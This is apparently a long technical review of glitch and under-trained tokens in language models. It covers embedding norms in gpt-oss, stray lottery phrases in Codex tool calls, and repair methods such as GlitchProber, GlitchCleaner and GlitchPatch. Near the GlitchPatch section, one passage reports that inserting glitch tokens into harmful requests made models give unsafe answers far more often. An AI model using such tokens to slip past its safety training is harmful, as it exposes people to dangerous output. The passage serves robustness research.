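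The longest embeddings include those of words common in reasoning and code, such as " accordingly" at 247 and " code" at 244. Among tokens that aren't plain English text, many of the longest embeddings belong to Chinese gambling and pornographic phrases, with lengths of about 195 to 213. Words in Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai also have some of the longest. Finke found this puzzling, because unused tokens should have short embeddings.

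The embeddings of these tokens are about a hundred times longer than those of the reserved markers, which suggests that the tokens were used in training. This inference holds only if the embeddings are untied, and a reader objected that OpenAI might have tied them. Figures in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* rule out tying for gpt-oss-120b, the model Finke believes the lengths come from. The largest singular value of its output matrix is 21.76, and no row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value, so an embedding of length 247 can't be one of those rows.

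As the same reader warned, many things affect an embedding's length, so the length can't show how often a token occurred or in what kind of document. OpenAI could also have copied the embeddings from an earlier model, in which case they would be evidence about that model's training text.

### Which tokens do the models recognise?

Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five models to translate each one and name its language, with four attempts per token. The models were GPT-5, its smaller mini and nano versions, and both gpt-oss models. In the published results, which list 49 tokens, GPT-5 was right every time for 18 and wrong every time for 19. For 11 tokens, all five models failed on every attempt. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated.

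The successes are strong evidence that the tokens were in the training text and that the models learned at least roughly what they mean. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-5's weights, so this kind of test is the only direct evidence about that model. A model can also fail a simpler task in a way that shows it has learned a token. GPT-5 answered with the Malayalam word for "people" when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population".

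Finke infers too much from the models' failure to recognise some tokens, concluding that these were probably not in the training data. Finke had selected them for their long embeddings, which in gpt-oss suggest that a token was in the training data. More likely, the tokens occurred in lists of spam where one phrase hardly helps to predict the next, so the models learned little about what they mean. If so, Zhang and colleagues were probably right that much of the spam reached pre-training, at least for gpt-oss.

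The post also concludes that GPT-5 and gpt-oss were trained on "phrases from adult websites". The phrases are typical of such sites, but OpenAI may have collected them elsewhere. Finke noticed that the recognised tokens had more search results on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where they appear in spam and in lists of words to block. The rank correlation between search results and correct answers was 0.448, so differences in GitHub results account for about a fifth of the variation in rank (0.448² ≈ 0.20). A phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, and Finke rightly calls this weak evidence.

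*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* used a score for unusual output vectors to find 植物百科通 (roughly "plant encyclopedia") in gpt-oss-120b without running the model. This glitch token was already well known among Chinese, Japanese and Korean users. The result confirms that the weights contain traces of such tokens, but an unusual output vector can't show where the string came from or what the model learned about it.

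### Lottery phrases in tool calls

In early 2026 the spam tokens began to appear in outputs without anyone having typed them. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, that the company's programming agent, Codex, was writing Chinese gambling phrases into messages and code. Another user posted logs from GPT-5.3-Codex dated 20 February. Similar reports followed for GPT-5.2 in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* and for GPT-5.4 in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*.

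OpenAI's support staff confirmed that they could see the characters in the logs. They asked whether other models did the same and later requested examples, but did not explain the cause in the thread. Users suspected hacking, hidden advertising or a polluted dataset.

The phrases appeared when the model was trying to make a tool call, a structured message that runs another program. In OpenAI's format, such a call contains the function's name, a control marker, the word "json" and the arguments, in that order. In the reported outputs, phrases such as 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") often appear just before "json", where the marker belongs. One log also has the Armenian word for "commentary" there, and the format uses a channel named "commentary" for these calls.

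So the model may have failed to produce the marker, or OpenAI's software may have blocked it. Either way, these rare tokens would have appeared because they had the next-highest scores. One user had set the number of allowed tool calls to zero and could not reproduce the problem after removing that setting and one other. A second user saw the phrases only in long conversations, so the setting can't be the whole explanation.

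The strings GPT-5.2 wrote included 东臣, one of the 11 tokens that no model in Finke's test could translate. GPT-5.2 was not in that test, but the overlap suggests that a model can produce such a token without learning its meaning. The outputs are therefore weak evidence about how much gambling text OpenAI used. The gpt-oss models use the same message format, so a researcher could block the marker in them and see whether the lottery phrases appear instead.

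## What happens inside a network when a token is rare

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the computation that produced the lottery phrases in the company's logs. With open models, researchers can record the numbers that each layer computes between the prompt and the answer. These recordings can show whether a network handles a rare token differently from a common one, and in which layers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state, the vector that the model passes from layer to layer at each position.

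### Activity for tokens that a model can't repeat

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0. It failed on 6,425, which the researchers counted as glitch tokens. They randomly selected an equal number of normal tokens and recorded the activity in all 32 layers while the model processed the request, before it wrote anything.

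For attention, they recorded the weights at the end of the prompt. Each layer of Llama 2 has 32 attention heads, and each head gives position j the weight

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

The head computes the vector q from the current position and the vector kⱼ from position j, each with d coordinates. The weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.9 on one token means the head copies almost entirely from that token.

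For the MLP, they recorded two vectors that the model multiplies entry by entry:

z = σ(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

Here x is the MLP's input, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. The first factor is the gate and the second is the data. If an entry of the gate is 0, the matching entry of the data has no effect. Each entry of z is a neuron, and Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer.

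Attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens but irregular for glitch tokens. In an example from Qwen-7B-Chat, the weights were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and above 0.8 for glitch tokens. When the researchers reduced the MLP values to two dimensions, the normal tokens formed a dense cluster and the glitch tokens were widely scattered.

Zhang and colleagues compared layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one group would have to move to match those of the other. For two equally long lists of numbers, it is the average gap between matching entries once both lists are sorted. The lists (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.8) have gaps of 0, 0.4 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.3. In Llama 2, the distance was largest from layer 19 to the final layer, 31. They conclude that the later layers amplify a disturbance that starts small.

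The scale of the values could also explain this. Activity in transformers tends to grow with depth, and multiplying all the values by ten also multiplies the Wasserstein distance by ten. Unless researchers rescale the MLP values first, later layers will look more different for that reason alone. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

The model's prediction also forms in the late layers. A short web page, *possible interpretability*, shows the most probable tokens after each layer of Llama-2-7b-chat. The probability of related tokens jumps at layer 20 for the normal token "Rec", but not for a glitch token. From roughly that layer on, a model about to copy a token should differ from one about to write something else, whatever went wrong earlier. The large differences in the late layers may therefore result from the failure.

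The comparison is also weak evidence about rarity. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo's strict test confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens, so nearly all of the 6,425 glitch tokens must have failed for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues also chose the normal tokens at random instead of matching them to the glitch tokens by language, length or type. If more of the glitch tokens were pieces of foreign words, for example, some of the differences would reflect that.

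### Predicting failure from activity

Zhang and colleagues used the differences to build a detector. It takes a random 10% of the vocabulary, tests whether the model can repeat each token, and records the attention and MLP values from selected late layers. It compresses these values to 75 numbers per token and uses them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups. The detector then runs the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary and checks each flagged token with the same repetition test.

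The detector found an average of 64% of the glitch tokens across five models, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter. It took 89 minutes per model, while testing every token took almost 27 hours. Its reported precision is 100% by design, because the last step discards any flagged token that the model can repeat.

We can estimate the classifier's own precision from the results obtained without that last step. For Llama 2, omitting the step lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.85 to 0.61. If the step removes only false alarms, these scores imply that slightly more than half of the flagged tokens were glitch tokens. Random choice would give 20%, so the activity does contain information about the failure. But the detector uses activity from the same prompt that defines the failure, just before the model answers, so it can predict the failure without identifying the cause.

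### Changing the activity

Changing the activity and checking whether the answer changes is a better test of cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons that were active for more than 99% of normal tokens and neurons that were inactive for all of them. When the prompt contained a glitch token, they added β to the first group's activity and divided the second group's by α, calculating both numbers from the average differences between glitch and normal tokens. For Llama 2, they made the changes in layers 19 to 28 because changes very close to the output worked less well.

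| Model | Share of vocabulary that failed | Repaired with calculated α and β | Repaired with fixed α and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 63% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 38% | 13% |
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 49% | 35% |
| Yi 6B | 13% | 53% | 42% |

The average repair rate was 50%, so activity in these layers affects whether the model repeats a token. The table is weaker evidence that the measured differences caused the failures, because in Llama 2 fixed numbers worked almost as well as calculated ones. Zhang and colleagues also report no control in which they changed randomly chosen neurons by the same amount.

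Rewording the prompt can also repair many tokens. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, tested the same Llama 2 model with a prompt that already contained the start of the answer, "Here is the repeated string:". They found 4,743 glitch tokens, 1,682 fewer than Zhang and colleagues. They had excluded 229 unsuitable tokens beforehand, so the new prompt probably accounts for at least 1,450 of the difference, over a fifth of the original list. A repair rate of 63% should be compared with that share rather than with zero.

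When a repair makes the model repeat a token correctly, the model must already have had enough information to identify that token, because α and β contain no information about which token is in the prompt. The model had failed because it didn't use this information properly, not because the token's embedding was blank. This may not be true of the tokens that stayed broken.

The changes also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45% to 42%, and the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt from 12.9% to 10.3%. Fine-tuning the model on 3,000 examples of correct repetition lowered the two scores far more, to 23% and 0.9%.

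*GlitchCleaner* (March 2026) is the closest recent work to a layer-by-layer trace. Fan and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance in each component of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from 2023. The differences grew with depth and were larger in the MLP's gate and data than in the output of attention. They then added small trainable matrices to the MLPs of late layers and switched them on only when the prompt contained a known glitch token. This repaired 87% of the glitch tokens on average. Because they trained the matrices on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers, the result shows that late layers are a good place to correct the output, but the fault could have arisen much earlier.

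### Neurons that affect rare words

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) started from the other end of the network. They asked which neurons in the last MLP have the most effect when the next word is an infrequent one. To switch off neuron i, they replaced its activation nᵢ with its average n̄ᵢ over many inputs, which changes the final hidden state h to

h′ = h + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ) · wᵢ

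where wᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state per unit of activation. The neuron's influence is the average size of the resulting change in the loss:

influence(i) = average of |L(h′) − L(h)|

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and an average activation of 1, and its vector w is (0.5, 0). Replacing its activation with the average adds −2 × (0.5, 0) = (−1, 0) to the hidden state. If the correct next token has the unembedding (2, 1), its logit falls by 2. The formula ignores the sign of the change in loss, so a neuron counts as influential whether it helps or hurts the prediction.

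Liu and colleagues used 25,088 tokens of web text and two families of open models, GPT-2 and Pythia. EleutherAI has released Pythia's training text and copies of the models saved at many points during training, so the researchers could follow how the pattern developed. Two papers from the same year, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), extended the work.

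| Paper | Models | What counts as a rare token |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Pythia 70M and 410M, three sizes of GPT-2 | The less frequent half, correctly spelled English words only |
| *Distributed Specialization* | Mainly Pythia 1B to 2.8B, the two largest GPT-2 models | The least frequent 15%, after removing the very rarest |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Pythia 410M, GPT2-xl | The less frequent half; an appendix instead gives fewer than 100 occurrences |

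None of these definitions is meant to identify glitch tokens. The spelling check in the first paper would remove " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the second paper excludes the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently across analyses. Liu and colleagues call the behavior of these rarest tokens an open question.

### A plateau that develops during training

When the researchers ranked the neurons by influence, most of the influential ones followed a power law:

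influence(rank) ≈ C · rank^(−κ)

For common tokens, Liu measured κ at 1.84, which means that a neuron's influence falls by a factor of about 3.6 when its rank doubles. For rare tokens, a few of the top-ranked neurons had more influence than this curve predicts. *Emergent Specialization* calls these neurons the plateau and, in one example, counts 1.7% of the layer among them, which would be about 70 neurons in Pythia 410M. *No Clustering, No Routing* finds only 15 to 20. These neurons exceeded the curve by more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as in the first paper, their influence was at least 1.65 times the predicted value.

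Early in training there was no plateau, and the power law also described the top neurons. These neurons then gradually rose above the curve, and the gap was largest late in training. This fits the finding in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) that models learn infrequent tokens much later than frequent ones. The plateau may appear late simply because the model learns to predict these words late.

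Switching off a neuron can also have a large effect on rare tokens without the neuron being specialised for them, because the loss is more sensitive when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Suppose that switching off a neuron lowers the correct token's logit by 0.5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the token had a probability of 90%, the loss rises by 0.06. If it had a probability of 1%, the loss rises by 0.50, about eight times as much. The size of the effect alone therefore isn't evidence of a dedicated neuron, although this difference in sensitivity doesn't obviously explain why only rare tokens produce a plateau.

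The neurons may also affect rare words in general without storing anything about a particular one. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), from which Liu and colleagues took their method, describes neurons that move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to be closer to those frequencies. A neuron of this kind could raise or lower the probabilities of thousands of rare tokens at once, regardless of their meanings.

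Researchers could separate these possibilities by switching off a plateau neuron and checking which logits change. If the logits of nearly all rare tokens shift together, the neuron adjusts predictions according to token frequency, but if only those of medical terms or surnames shift, its role is more specific.

### A separate group or the same neurons?

The three papers increasingly support a shared system. In the first, rare-token neurons tended to be active together, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of a coordinated subnetwork. But the correlations in that paper's appendix are tiny, with none above 0.052. In two of the five models, neurons that boost rare tokens were no more strongly correlated with one another than randomly chosen neurons were.

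*Distributed Specialization* tests whether the plateau neurons form clusters, meaning groups whose activity is more closely related within the group than outside it. Modularity, the usual measure of this, was 0.27 to 0.39 for plateau neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the five models, and the paper concludes that there are no distinct clusters. That conclusion is too strong, since plateau neurons scored higher in all five. The follow-up by Liu used a different version of the score and found almost no difference (0.03 to 0.05 against 0.04 in Pythia 410M). So the evidence for clusters is weak and depends on the measure.

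Both follow-ups also looked for attention heads specific to rare tokens. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. In GPT2-xl, switching off the most important head reduced the plateau neurons' activity by 8.2%, while switching off a random head reduced it by 7.4%. Removing every head in a layer reduced it by 45%. The plateau neurons therefore seem to receive input from many heads.

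Liu also describes the plateau neurons as largely inactive for common tokens. The ranking doesn't establish this, because the same neurons could rank near the top for common tokens without rising above the power law. A more direct test would be to compare the most influential neurons for rare tokens with those for common tokens. If 15 of the top 20 were the same, there would be little reason to call them a separate system for rare words.

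### Reading a rare token and predicting one

We can learn very little from the plateau neurons about how a model interprets "mox7" in a question, because reading a token and predicting it are different tasks. To read the token, the model must turn its embedding into information that later layers and positions can use. Predicting the token depends on the unembedding, and the token need not have appeared earlier in the text.

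The experiments on rare-token neurons measure only prediction. The neurons studied are in the last MLP, and no attention layer follows it to carry its output to another position. These neurons can therefore change the next token, but they can't help the model process a word in the prompt and use it later in the answer.

A model can also seem to understand a token that it can't copy, as DeepSeek-V3 did with "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT". Fan and colleagues report what looks like another case in a later version of the model, which answered "e-x-i-m-p-l-e" when asked to spell "ispiele". The token is probably a piece of the German word "Beispiele" ("examples"), so the model seems to have learned its meaning but not its spelling.

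Most of the evidence about reading comes from the early layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses activation patching to study how Llama 2 7B combines the two tokens of a split word. This method runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the gap between the two results this closes. Copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. It closed only 6% for ordinary pairs of words that needed no joining. Llama 2 therefore does much of the combining long before layer 19, where *GlitchProber* finds its largest differences.

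Some early attention heads seem to favour rare tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found a head in the first layer of translation models that pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences tested. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) found a similar head in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M. That head matters for reciting memorised paragraphs. Attending to rare tokens would help with this because a rare word is a good clue to which paragraph the model is in. The follow-up studies on rare-token neurons could not have found such heads because they examined attention only in later layers.

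The early layers also contain neurons that respond to particular tokens or short sequences, as *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports for Meta's OPT models. Training can't tune such a neuron to a token that never occurs in the training data.

In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has difficulty reading rare tokens because it looks up a token's embedding once and never uses the token's identity again. In a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, the embeddings of rare tokens got shorter during training while those of common tokens got longer. The researchers estimate that even the rarest tokens in their sample would occur about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text, so these tokens are much better trained than "mox7".

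They also swapped pairs of similar words, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", in otherwise identical sentences. The hidden states stayed close together until the last few layers. This is a useful comparison for *GlitchProber* because it shows that late differences can also appear between ordinary tokens. But the researchers didn't adjust the distances for the length of the hidden-state vectors, so a small distance in an early layer doesn't prove that the hidden states had lost the information about which word was used.

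Activation patching could locate the failure for a glitch token more directly. An experimenter could write the string as several familiar tokens in one prompt and as the single glitch token in another, then copy the hidden state from the last of the familiar tokens into the glitch token's position, one layer at a time. If copying at layer 2 produced a correct answer, the later layers could use a good representation, so the problem would be in reading the token. If the model recognised the string but still couldn't output the single token, the problem would be in predicting it. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a glitch token in a current open model.

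### Do models file rare material in a distinct place?

Every token, whether "the" or "mox7", has its own row in the embedding table. Outside that table, neither experiment provides good evidence that rare material has a special location. In *GlitchProber*, the normal tokens form a cluster and the glitch tokens are scattered, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strange tokens shared a single store. The rare-token neurons are spread through a layer that also processes common words, and the words used to find them were mostly ordinary English.

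*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, describes rare facts as sharing neurons with frequent material, where interference from that material can easily overwrite them. If this also holds for rare tokens, a model's few associations with a name like " petertodd" would be mixed in with its knowledge of many other things rather than stored separately.

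*TIDE* adds extra tables to a transformer that store information about each token in a separate entry, and every layer can add information from these tables to the hidden state. Researchers could erase one token's entries and see what information about it the model loses. They can erase a token's embedding in a standard transformer just as easily, but whatever the model learned about the string through other tokens would remain in the shared layers.

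## GlitchPatch: what a model knows when the token is split up

A model that fails on the token " petertodd" may still have learned about the Bitcoin developer from text that spells his name with other tokens. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same string split into several ordinary tokens. OpenAI seems to have run a rough version of this experiment by accident in February 2023.

### The day ChatGPT stopped glitching

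Around 14 February 2023, ChatGPT began to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and most other known glitch tokens correctly. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although GPT-3 models in the company's test interface still behaved strangely.

ChatGPT's poems about " petertodd" changed too. Watkins had found the earlier ones almost mystical, but the new ones were plain verses praising the Bitcoin developer. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins suggested that the string was now split into " pet", "erto" and "dd". The model could link these pieces with the names Peter and Todd, which mostly occur together in text about cryptocurrency.

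By January 2024, in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins doubted there had been a patch. Watkins thought it more likely that OpenAI had replaced the model with one that used a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which alone would have removed most of the glitches. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong user AdamYedidia, shows that the new vocabulary splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", which are all common.

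The evidence for a new vocabulary is good. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 13 February announce an update to the free model and a switch to a faster version, called "Turbo", for paying users. They don't mention glitch tokens or a tokeniser. But OpenAI soon offered developers a ChatGPT model called gpt-3.5-turbo, which Willison lists as using the new vocabulary.

Strings that have their own token in both vocabularies are even better evidence. The newer models still failed on one of these, " davidjl". Willison noted in June 2023 that GPT-4, which also uses the new vocabulary, read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens* (2023) lists another, " guiActive", among the tokens that ChatGPT had trouble repeating in May. Both were on Rumbelow and Watkins's published list, so a patch based on that list should have fixed them.

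The episode is much weaker evidence about what the old model had learned. OpenAI probably changed the weights along with the vocabulary, so the poems about Bitcoin could come from different training. Watkins gave no counts, and GPT-3 had already sometimes connected the single token with cryptocurrency. A better experiment would change how the string is split while keeping the weights fixed.

### Reading text in unfamiliar pieces

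A tokeniser normally splits a given word the same way every time, so a model rarely sees it split differently in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested whether models could still perform well with other splits. They ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the prompts either at random into smaller tokens or into single characters. The table shows how much of their usual score the models kept.

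| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, but on some tasks a different split helped. Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received single characters. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits came in groups of three from the right, as in 1,234,567,890.

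Base models seemed to do far worse. Given a prompt split into single characters, they produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". But when Zheng and colleagues asked for a single word back, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 90.8% right, close to the tuned version's 92.0%. Neither version did much better than chance at telling a correctly spelled word in unusual pieces from a real misspelling. The researchers conclude that both versions recognise the words but treat them as misspelled, and that the base model then imitates the bad spelling. A base model that produces garbled text after a split may therefore still have recognised the string.

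The ability also varies across languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the random splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its score, Qwen3 8B 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces.

### Deleting a merge

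Both of these studies split the whole prompt, but repairing a glitch token requires splitting only that token. *GlitchPatch* began with the simplest method, deleting the merge that creates the glitch token so that the tokeniser stops one step earlier. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B.

But it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, and total failures went up. In Qwen3.8, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without that merge, "Infrastructure" reaches the model in three pieces, and the model fails on a word it handled well before.

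Splitting the tokens further didn't reliably help. In Llama, going back two merges repaired fewer tokens than going back one, and going back three repaired slightly more. In Qwen3.8, going back two worked best. The researchers therefore left the tokeniser alone and looked for a separate replacement for each glitch token.

### How the repair works on "mox7"

The repair starts from a scan of the model's vocabulary for tokens that fail repetition, spelling or length. For each of these glitch tokens, a program searches for a replacement:

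1. It finds the ways to build the same string from normal tokens.
2. It ranks them with a quick estimate and keeps the best eight.
3. It tries these eight in full prompts and picks the most useful one.
4. It checks that one on four new prompts, and saves it only if the model passes all four.

For "mox7", the obvious split is "mox" and "7", but "mox" is a leftover that the model can't read either, so the program excludes it. That leaves "m", "ox", "7" and "m", "o", "x", "7". The quick estimate is

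J = Σ f(vⱼ) + 0.5 · Σ f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) + 0.02 · (n − 1)

where n is the number of pieces and f is the share of three test prompts on which the model fails for a piece or a neighbouring pair. Lower is better. Suppose the model fails one prompt in three for the pairs "ox" + "7", "o" + "x" and "x" + "7", and none for anything else. The three-piece split then has J = 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.04 = 0.21, and the four-piece split has J = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.06 = 0.39.

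Both are among the best eight, so the program tries both in full. Each has to pass one test of repetition, one of spelling and one of length. Twelve further prompts decide between them:

U = F/12 − 2 · R/P − 0.02 · (n − 1)/8

Here P is the number of these prompts the model passed with the original token, F is the number of failures the split repairs, and R is the number of passes it breaks. Suppose the model passed four of the twelve prompts with "mox7" as a single token. The three-piece split repairs seven of the eight failures and breaks none of the passes, so U = 7/12 − 0.005 = 0.58. The four-piece split repairs all eight failures but breaks one of the four passes, so U = 8/12 − 2/4 − 0.0075 = 0.16. The program chooses the three-piece split because the formula penalises new failures heavily.

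From then on, a program looks up every token of a prompt in the table of saved replacements before the model receives the prompt. When the program finds "mox7", it replaces that token with the three pieces. The text and the model's weights stay the same.

### Ten models and three rival repairs

*GlitchPatch* reports results for ten open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, GLM and DeepSeek families. It compares the method with three repairs that work inside the model: GlitchProber, GlitchCleaner, and GlitchEdit, which mixes the token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens.

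| Test | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | Splitting the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens repaired | – | 24.6% | 58.4% | 70.7% | 85.1% |
| Questions about a named entity | 43.7% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a whole sentence | 39.5% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing code | 52.6% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% | 68.3% |

The first row averages all ten models, and the others cover 2,000 random glitch tokens in each of five models. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did better in tests by the researchers who developed them, so the size of the gap depends on the models and the definition of a glitch token. The results change little when only tokens that the model couldn't repeat are counted. Splitting repaired 82.2% of these, and GlitchCleaner repaired 68.3%.

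Repair depends heavily on how the token is split. Cutting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired only 48% to 54% of them in the three models tested, even with no limit on length. Because the program chooses among eight splits, it could pick one that worked only by luck, but the final test used new prompts, and about 98% of the saved replacements in Qwen3.8 passed it.

The method left 3,681 of Qwen3.8's 29,451 glitch tokens unrepaired. Of these, 1,473 can't be split any other way, mostly because they are single bytes or other short units. For most of the rest, the best split helped too little to be worth saving. The program also stops trying to repair a token if the model fails all twelve prompts with it, since there are then no passing results to preserve. That affected only about 0.1% of the tokens, but these are probably some of the most severe glitches.

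GlitchPatch does almost no harm to performance on ordinary inputs. If a prompt contains no token from the table, the model receives the same input as it would without GlitchPatch, so the reported rate of 0% for newly broken tokens follows from the design. Across four general benchmarks and all ten models, 489 questions contained a replaceable token. Replacing these tokens changed seven answers, five of them for the better. Accuracy on questions about the words next to a replaced token changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

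Building the table took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and prompts with a replaced token took less than 1% longer to answer. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the weights. The method doesn't alter what a model writes, so it would not have kept lottery phrases out of Codex's tool calls.

The researchers also inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests and found that three models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% after the repair. They give no figure for the same requests without a glitch token, so it is hard to say how many of the unsafe answers the tokens caused.

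### When the split string gets a better answer

Most of the 85% is weak evidence of what the models know. A model can copy a string from familiar pieces without having seen the whole, as GPT-J did with all 100 nonsense strings in Rumbelow and Watkins's test. Splitting also makes spelling easier. Because the model can write its answer in pieces too, a correct repetition doesn't show whether the model had trouble reading the single token or predicting it.

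*GlitchPatch* doesn't report results for under-trained tokens separately, so it is also unclear how many of the repaired tokens were rare in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair failed on 3,304 tokens. That is about six times as many as Land and Bartolo's strict test confirmed as under-trained in Llama 3 8B, so in principle the failures could include all of the under-trained tokens. This is unlikely, because many under-trained tokens are long names made of common pieces.

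The questions about entities are more useful, because answering them requires some knowledge of what the name refers to. Splitting the token raised the score from 43.7% to 69.3%. However, the judge, another language model, only had to decide whether an answer was factually relevant to the entity, so a model could pass by guessing the subject from the pieces of the name. A test with invented names built from similar pieces would have shown how high a model can score by guessing.

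Another measure, which doesn't rely on a judge, is the model's loss on the 32 tokens after the glitch token. This loss fell by 3.8% on average when the model received the pieces. Those 32 tokens are identical in both versions, so the pieces seem to help the model predict what follows. But part of the improvement may come from removing a disruptive token, and replacing it with an ordinary invented name would do that too.

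A model can give an odd answer about a token even when it has the relevant information. When asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, one model described a game about building forts. It described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, and also when the glitch token was split up. The single token conveyed at most a trace of the word "fort".

The same caution applies to " petertodd". Even if ChatGPT's old model had known about the developer, that wouldn't mean GPT-3's villains were a distorted version of that knowledge. The tokeniser would have encoded every exact occurrence of " petertodd" in GPT-3's training data as one token, so anything the model learned through the pieces must have come from other spellings, such as "Peter Todd". A correct answer to the split string therefore can't show which documents shaped the single token's vector.

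If the villains came from what GPT-3 had read about the developer, the split string should also have produced more villains than other names did. The new ChatGPT's friendly verses are weak evidence against this, because ChatGPT was a different model and tended to be polite about everyone.

### When the split string fails too

A model can evidently know a word and still fail on it when it is split into unfamiliar pieces, so failure after a split doesn't prove that the model doesn't know the string. In the experiment with deleted merges, Llama 3.1 8B failed on about 10,300 tokens that it had previously handled correctly, and Qwen3.8 failed on "Infrastructure" in the same way.

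The evidence that a model hasn't learned a string would be stronger if it failed with several different splits and with the ordinary spelling, including spaces and capitals. It should also succeed with well-known strings of similar length, in the same language, when they are split the same way. The 11 Chinese tokens that neither GPT-5 nor gpt-oss could translate in Finke's test would be good candidates for this test. If gpt-oss translated them from single characters, it would have learned the phrases but not the tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reads such phrases in shorter pieces than GPT-4o does and explains them better, which is some evidence for this pattern.

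Splitting a token can also remove knowledge that a model has only through that token. DeepSeek-V3's link between "kasarangang" and temperature may be an example. The word would normally have been one token in Cebuano text, so its pieces may never have occurred together in training. If DeepSeek-V3 lost the link when given the pieces, that would be evidence that it had learned a real association through the single token.

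## Teaching a model new words and asking what they mean

DeepSeek has not published its training text, so outside researchers cannot check what its models learned from text containing "kasarangang". Most accidental glitch tokens have the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by making a token and choosing what it should mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

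### One new vector in a frozen model

Neologism learning, as they call the method, has four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it a copy of an unrelated word's embedding.
2. Put the token into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." Here "~short" stands for the new token.
3. Pair each request with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't.
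4. Train the new embedding to make the chosen answers more likely, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

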